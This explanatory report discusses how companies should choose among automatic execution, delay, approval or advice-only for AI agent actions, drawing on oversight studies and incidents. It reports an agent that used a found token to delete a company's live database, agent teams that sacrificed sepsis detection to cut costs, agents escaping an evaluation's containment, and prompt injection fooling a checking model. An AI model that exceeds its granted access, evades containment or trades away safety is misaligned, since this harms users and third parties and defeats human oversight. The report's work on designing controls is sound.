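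*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch each step and approve important actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, and a participant believed it even though the cart showed only two.

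Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, much as Grigorev had thought. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

Checking finished work has a similar weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure but often missed those that passed the available tests, while remaining highly confident.

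Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise agents during the work, because reviewing the output misses errors. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) supports this with a study of 16 people, in which taking part in the agent's decisions affected both the results and how well people understood the task. Such supervision may suit a financial model that someone must defend to her employer, but over hundreds of routine commands it would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

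### What experienced users do

Experienced users are more likely than new users to let an AI agent work without approval, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of how people use its agents. New users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%.

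Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures don't show whether the newer strategy is safer. Only 32% of interruptions provided missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

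People also need enough time to interrupt an agent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found a password-like token on the user's computer and sent the deletion request straight to the cloud company Railway. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to those requests too.

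### Can other agents do the reviewing?

Auto mode uses one model to check another. A company might go further and have a team of agents review one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

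The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents couldn't do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost about $1,445 a patient even without treating anyone unnecessarily. The researchers wanted to see how much safety the agents would give up to save money.

Teams usually gave up more than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the other two. But on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was the smallest, at three points. A model's performance on one task was therefore a poor predictor of how a team would behave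 on another.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, whether each programmer had a reviewer, programmers reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to look specifically for safety problems didn't reliably help either.

Teams seem to have done worse mainly because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found a problem they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents outperformed teams on the sepsis task by an average of 24 points. The gap shrank to four points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap on the news task.

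The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, let it change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This brought most teams close to the level of a single agent, although one model still fell eight points short on the news task.

The study used only Claude models and tasks with conflicting goals, so other teams may behave differently. It also didn't test auto mode, which has clear authority to block an action. But checking actions one at a time would probably miss the harm in the sepsis task, because each change to the program is an ordinary edit inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without checking. The program would harm patients only once a hospital used it, so someone has to be responsible for testing the whole program before then.

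## Which actions of an AI agent should run, wait or need approval?

A company that deploys an AI agent has to decide, for each kind of action, whether the agent may act at once, must wait for a possible veto or must wait for approval. If the company knew the error rates, it could decide by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review prevents, but it usually has to decide before it knows them. Seven questions can settle much of the choice without those rates. The company should ask them in order, because some answers rule out one of the three options.

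### Seven questions to ask in order

1. Does the law require a person to decide? If so, as with refusals of health cover in California, automatic execution isn't available, however much it would save.
2. Can anyone undo the action, and who? Citigroup could reverse its $81 trillion error because the money had only moved between its own ledgers. Alexey Grigorev got his deleted database back only because Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see. An undo function is worth less if it expires, belongs to another company or needs the recipient's cooperation.
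3. Would anyone notice the error in time? Robodebt's wrong debts looked like savings to the department that collected them. A delay or a later review helps only if some particular person would see evidence of the mistake.
4. Does harm arrive faster than a person can respond? Beanstalk lost its assets in a single transaction, so only software could have stopped the theft. Waiting can also do harm, as when a thief keeps spending on a stolen card while an agent asks for permission to block it.
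5. How much can repetition add? Knight Capital's orders were individually unremarkable, but its server produced 4 million executions in 45 minutes.
6. Who bears the loss? In Michigan, claimants paid for the software's false accusations of fraud. An organisation tends to underestimate losses that fall on other people, so it should notify them before it acts and should have to prove its own case.
7. Does the reviewer have the information, time and power to refuse? Allegheny County's screeners could look up a family's real history. Dutch officials didn't know why the model had flagged a family, and Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim.

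If the reviewer lacks any of those three things, the company can't count her approval as a safeguard. It then has to supply what is missing, set a limit or delay that works without her, or take the tool away from the agent.

| Regime | When it fits | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution with review afterwards | The company can undo the action itself, and errors will come to light in time | A complete log and random checks |
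| Automatic execution within hard limits | Each error costs little, or waiting would cost more than a mistaken action | Limits on the total as well as on each action |
| Delayed execution | The action is hard to undo, but someone would spot a mistake during the wait | A notice that reaches that person, and a veto that works |
| Ratification | Nobody can fully undo the action and waiting is cheap, or the law requires a person | A reviewer with independent information, time and power to refuse |
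| Advice only | The action is rare and a mistake could be ruinous, or the action would loosen the agent's own limits | No tool that lets the agent carry out the action |

When two of these options suit an action, the company should usually choose the one that needs less human attention, because unnecessary requests make reviewers worse at handling the others.

### Seven actions, classified

| Action | Regime |
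|---|---|
| Refunding a customer $40 | Automatic execution within hard limits |
| Paying $40,000 to a new account | Ratification |
| Deleting a production database | Advice only |
| Isolating a server under attack | Automatic execution within hard limits |
| Publishing a statement | Ratification |
| Stopping someone's benefit | Ratification |
| Widening the agent's own permissions | Advice only |

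A company will rarely recover a mistaken $40 refund, but the loss is too small to justify a review. A review that costs $4 and catches 60% of errors pays for itself only when more than one refund in six is wrong. Repeated losses are the greater danger, since customers may discover that the agent grants any refund they ask for. A company that normally makes 20 refunds a day could cap the daily total at $2,000, or 50 refunds, and allow one per order. A person should still handle complaints from customers whom the agent refuses, because those customers bear the loss when a refusal is wrong.

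The $40,000 payment is very hard to recover if the account belongs to a fraudster. Delaying the payment wouldn't help much, because the real supplier can't see that it's scheduled and will complain only when the money fails to arrive. The reviewer has to find evidence outside the agent's summary, for example by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. Suppose one in 200 requests to pay a new account is fraudulent, a call costs $10 in staff time, and calls expose 60% of the frauds. Each call would prevent an average loss of $120. Approving the payment without calling would cost less but prevent almost none of that loss.

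Companies rarely delete production databases, so having an engineer do it adds little work, while a mistake could end the business. The agent can prepare the command and list what it would delete, including the number of rows and the time of the last change. The engineer then runs it from an account that the agent can't use. The cloud provider should also keep the deleted data for a few days, as Railway now does, in case the engineer is wrong. These steps aren't necessary for a temporary test database that the agent created an hour earlier.

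Isolating a server means cutting its network connections so that an intruder can't reach other machines. The agent should do this without waiting for approval, because an intruder can copy data within minutes and staff can reconnect the server later if it turns out to be healthy. But an attacker who learns what triggers isolation could use false alarms to shut down the company's whole network. A hard limit might let the agent isolate at most three servers an hour, and none whose loss would endanger people.

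*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sketches a different division for an agent that has five minutes to handle each alert on a telecoms network. The agent repairs minor faults itself but has to pass severe ones to a person. When a fault is severe, a wrong repair does more harm, but so does waiting. The company could address both risks by letting the agent contain a severe fault immediately and requiring a person to approve the repair.

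A person should approve most public statements before an agent releases them, because nobody can recall a statement once other people have copied it, and most can wait an hour. Approval also works better for statements than for computer commands, because the reviewer sees the exact words that will go out, whereas a command may do something its text doesn't show. She still needs a source for any fact she can't check by reading. For an urgent safety warning, the company could instead approve the wording in advance and let the agent send it when a specified fault occurs.

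Stopping a benefit can cause a family to lose its home, and back payments won't restore it. An official should make the decision after the claimant has had a chance to respond, and payments should continue in the meantime. Stopping payments automatically after a waiting period would repeat the mistake of Australia's Robodebt scheme, because a claimant who missed a letter would lose her income by default.

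Widening permissions is different from the other six actions because it changes which of them the agent can take. If an agent can raise its own payment limit, the limit doesn't constrain it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose putting the rules for changing an application's permissions in a specification that separate software enforces, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's self-restraint. The agent can ask for more access, and a person can grant it for one task with an expiry time.

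The separate software also has to cover indirect routes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database never asked for more access, because it found a token on the user's computer. Hsu and colleagues, who propose a standard reliability profile for banks' agents, treat creating sub-agents and passing credentials to them as a separate risk. They also point out that three agents can together do something that none of them is allowed to do alone, if one retrieves the data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

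### Freezing an account when the criteria conflict

Suppose a bank's agent suspects that a thief has taken over a customer's account. The thief could empty the account within minutes, which favours freezing it automatically. But a mistaken freeze may leave the customer unable to pay her rent. In the EU, she may also have a right to a human decision.

The length of the freeze matters more than who starts it. Suppose one alert in five is a real theft that would cost $3,000, and the other four are false. If a one-day freeze costs each innocent customer $50 in inconvenience, stopping the theft costs the four of them $200. If a week-long freeze makes their rent payments fail and costs each of them $1,000, the total is $4,000, which is more than the theft.

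The bank can therefore let the agent freeze the account for a day and require a person to approve any extension. It can also limit the freeze to transfers to new recipients, so that existing payments such as rent still go out. Some innocent customers will still lose a day without anyone reviewing their case, and a thief may wait and return after a freeze lapses because nobody was on duty to extend it. A bank that can't staff its fraud desk at weekends has to decide which of these mistakes it would rather risk.

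### Why stopping should be automatic and restarting deliberate

The payment agent that overpaid suppliers by $20,000 an hour shows why restarting an agent requires stronger evidence than stopping it. Suppose halting it costs $200 an hour in late fees and lost discounts. Halting is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that it is overpaying, and a crude signal, such as an unusual daily total, can easily justify that much suspicion. By the same arithmetic, the company should restart the agent only when it is about 99% sure that the fault is gone, and it can rarely be that sure without finding the cause.

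Software can check a total against a threshold immediately, but a person needs time to diagnose a fault. Knight's engineers made the firm's losses worse by trying to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. Software that restarts itself without a diagnosis may repeat the error, as MCAS did each time the pilots corrected it. Anyone who sees a problem should therefore be able to stop an agent, but only a named person who has seen evidence of the cause should restart it.

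Microsoft has proposed a similar rule for its own models. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the company's draft of September 2026 requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition. Once that condition is met, a model may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation, and it must never resist a shutdown. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft isn't yet training its models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Even a model trained on these rules could break them, so a company would still want separate software that can stop the agent.

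Stock exchanges resume trading automatically after 15 minutes because their halts are meant to give buyers and sellers time to think, which only requires time to pass. The rule still holds for halts caused by a software fault, because waiting 15 minutes does not fix the fault.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. During the Flash Crash, many firms' trading systems paused automatically, which removed buyers the market needed. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records between systems can leave some records in neither.

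Designers therefore have to decide what state the system should stop in. The profile by Hsu and colleagues requires an agent that works without approval to fall back into a safe state that the bank has defined and tested. Completely switching off an agent that calculates benefits would leave families without income. A safer stop would keep paying last month's amounts and suspend all new refusals and debts. The agent that moves customer records would finish or reverse the current move before halting.

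### How many clean actions should earn an agent more freedom?

A company can begin by approving an agent's actions and relax the regime as evidence builds up. Suppose the agent has taken n independent actions and careful checks have found no failures. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

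(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 actions without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of actions, so the agent would need 30,000 actions without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If one action fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the agent would need about 47,000 actions, including the failed one, to support the same rate.

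The number of error-free cases the company needs before it drops a check depends on the stakes. Having a person approve $40 refunds is worth the cost only if more than one in six is wrong, so fewer than 20 refunds without an error are enough to drop approval. The $10 phone call before a $40,000 payment is worthwhile until the fraud rate among these requests falls below about one in 2,400. Showing that would take 7,200 payments without fraud, or 69 years at two a week, so the company should keep calling.

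A long record of success doesn't make a potentially catastrophic action low-risk. If a mistake would cost $10 million, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still means an expected loss of $1,000 each time the agent acts. Agents also take such actions, like deleting a production database, too rarely to establish a record.

The rule also holds only if the checks find every failure. If they find only 60%, the 3 becomes 5, and the agent needs 50,000 clean actions instead of 30,000. Approvals from someone who clicks without reading are not evidence that the actions were clean. The record also doesn't protect against an attacker who behaves honestly until the company relaxes its checks, because the attacker's next request won't resemble the previous ones.

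A new model resets the count because it may make fewer mistakes on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled. A new task also resets it because different things can go wrong. Handling thirty thousand refunds is little evidence that an agent can recognise a forged invoice. Hsu and colleagues tie each profile to a specific combination of model version, tools, credentials and working environment. Changes that could alter the behaviour the bank tested ordinarily void the profile, while smaller ones may require only a partial retest.

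Frequent updates make this a serious constraint. An agent that takes 300 actions a day needs 100 days to reach 30,000, so if its developer replaces the model every two months, no version will reach that number. The company can shorten the wait by giving the new model thousands of past requests, without letting it act, and checking its answers. This tests how the model handles familiar cases, but not how suppliers, customers or attackers will respond to it. Keeping tight limits for the first few weeks would reduce the harm from unexpected responses.

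### How published schemes draw the line

Guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, differs on whether an agent may make low-risk changes without approval. Under *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, the agent takes low-risk, reversible actions by itself, takes medium-risk ones while keeping the operator informed, and waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. The stricter baseline in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets an agent read without approval but requires one reviewer even for a low-risk change.

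| Scheme | What the agent may do without approval | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, reliability guidance | Low-risk reversible actions, and medium-risk ones with notice | High-risk or irreversible actions |
| AWS, security guidance | Reading | Any change, with stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages |
| Huang and Zhou | Actions on an approved list | Anything on neither the approved list nor the forbidden one |
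| Hsu and colleagues | Whatever the bank specifies, within limits it has tested | Depends on which of five tiers the bank claims |
| Microsoft's draft code | Work up to an agreed stopping condition | Any continuation or restart after that point |

The stricter AWS baseline would be tiring to follow, since an agent that updates 200 customer records a day would need 200 approvals. The same page warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping. As an alternative, AWS suggests standing approvals, each limited to a specific command, pattern of inputs or resource. It advises against approving a whole type of operation at once. Almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had done this for some shell commands.

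AWS also wants fixed rules to determine how risky an action is. Instructions hidden in a web page or email could mislead a language model that reads the same text as the agent, causing it to rate a dangerous action as safe. Anthropic's auto mode deals with this by hiding such content from the model that checks the agent. Fixed rules are more predictable, but someone has to foresee each danger. Rules and model checks fail on different actions, so a company with valuable data has reason to use both.

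Most of these schemes sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can reverse them, with less weight given to the harm a delay could do. Isolating an important server is a high-risk action, so under the AWS tiers it would wait for a person's approval even while an intruder copied data. Hsu and colleagues take more account of urgency. Their example of the most autonomous tier is software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, under rules the bank has set in advance.

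They also rank a fully autonomous agent that can only read, judged by its actions alone, as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click. Access to sensitive data can change that ranking, since an agent that reads medical records could leak them.

The schemes also differ in what happens when nobody answers an approval request. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer and then falling back to a safe default, which its security guidance says typically means blocking the action. Blocking suits a payment but not a warning about a gas leak, so the company should choose the default separately for each action.

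Microsoft's draft describes how a model should behave and leaves customers to build the limits around it. Hennis reports that, under the draft, a model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code, so customers will need to plan for agents that stop without finishing. The draft covers only Microsoft's own models, not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

### The dispute over fully autonomous agents

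Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as users give an AI agent more control. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, but say the balance of risks and benefits depends on the task and on what those people actually do.

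Several developers want fewer approvals. Microsoft argued in a response to US standards officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, warned in their responses that people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them. OpenAI designed its web-browsing agent Operator to ask before actions with real-world consequences, to require the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and to refuse some high-risk tasks.

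These positions differ less than they seem to, because someone could consistently hold that no agent should control its own limits and that most of its actions should need no approval. An agent that pays invoices without approval but can't exceed limits enforced by other software isn't fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' definition. The developers' proposals also don't amount to letting an agent escape its constraints.

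The two sides differ more on whether the constraints will hold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation that was supposed to contain them, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' caution. A company that relies on limits instead of people must keep testing those limits as agents get better at evading them. Developers sell autonomy, so they have a commercial reason to be optimistic about those tests.

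More human involvement does not necessarily reduce risk. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, most approved a clearly dangerous command. Hsu and colleagues argue that in banks, an agent that works without approval but has a tested safe state may be less dangerous than one that depends on an inattentive supervisor.

The evidence for banning agents that can remove their own limits is stronger than the evidence for requiring approval of each action. A person can spend an afternoon setting a limit on total payments, and the limit then applies to every payment, whereas a person who approves each payment may tire. But a limit covers only the harms that someone thought of, so as agents take on less predictable work, companies will have to choose between keeping people closely involved and leaving some of that work undone.

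### Where the criteria would have failed

The criteria wouldn't have prevented every loss in the historical cases. Much of Bybit's design would have met them, because its three signers seemed to have the information they needed. Asking where that information came from might have exposed the weakness, but only if someone had imagined that the display could show false information.

The answers to these questions would also have supported the review and delay that Compound applied to its faulty change. Because the questions are about the change itself, a person answering them could easily overlook how long it would take to correct a mistake in it.

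Limiting the agent to advice might not have saved Grigorev's database either, because he thought the agent's plan was reasonable and could well have run the command himself.

Under the criteria, Knight's orders would have run automatically within a hard limit. The firm already had a limit but hadn't connected it to its order software. A company that fills in a table of regimes can make the same mistake, so it should try to exceed each limit before relying on it.

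The questions are also applied to one system or action at a time. Someone using them would have missed the combined effect of many firms' pauses in the Flash Crash, and the danger in the finished sepsis program, where each edit was easy to reverse.

Wrong answers to these questions are the hardest problem. Boeing expected pilots to correct MCAS quickly, so it could have confidently answered yes to the questions about noticing and undoing an error. The question about repetition would have been more useful.

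Robodebt's managers could have answered that the department would refund mistaken debts and that recipients could object. Both answers would have sounded acceptable to anyone who didn't know how few people still had payslips from 2010. Having an outsider answer the questions would reduce this risk, but outsiders can be misled too. An official intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, so the outsider would need to check a sample of the debts against recipients' actual fortnightly pay.
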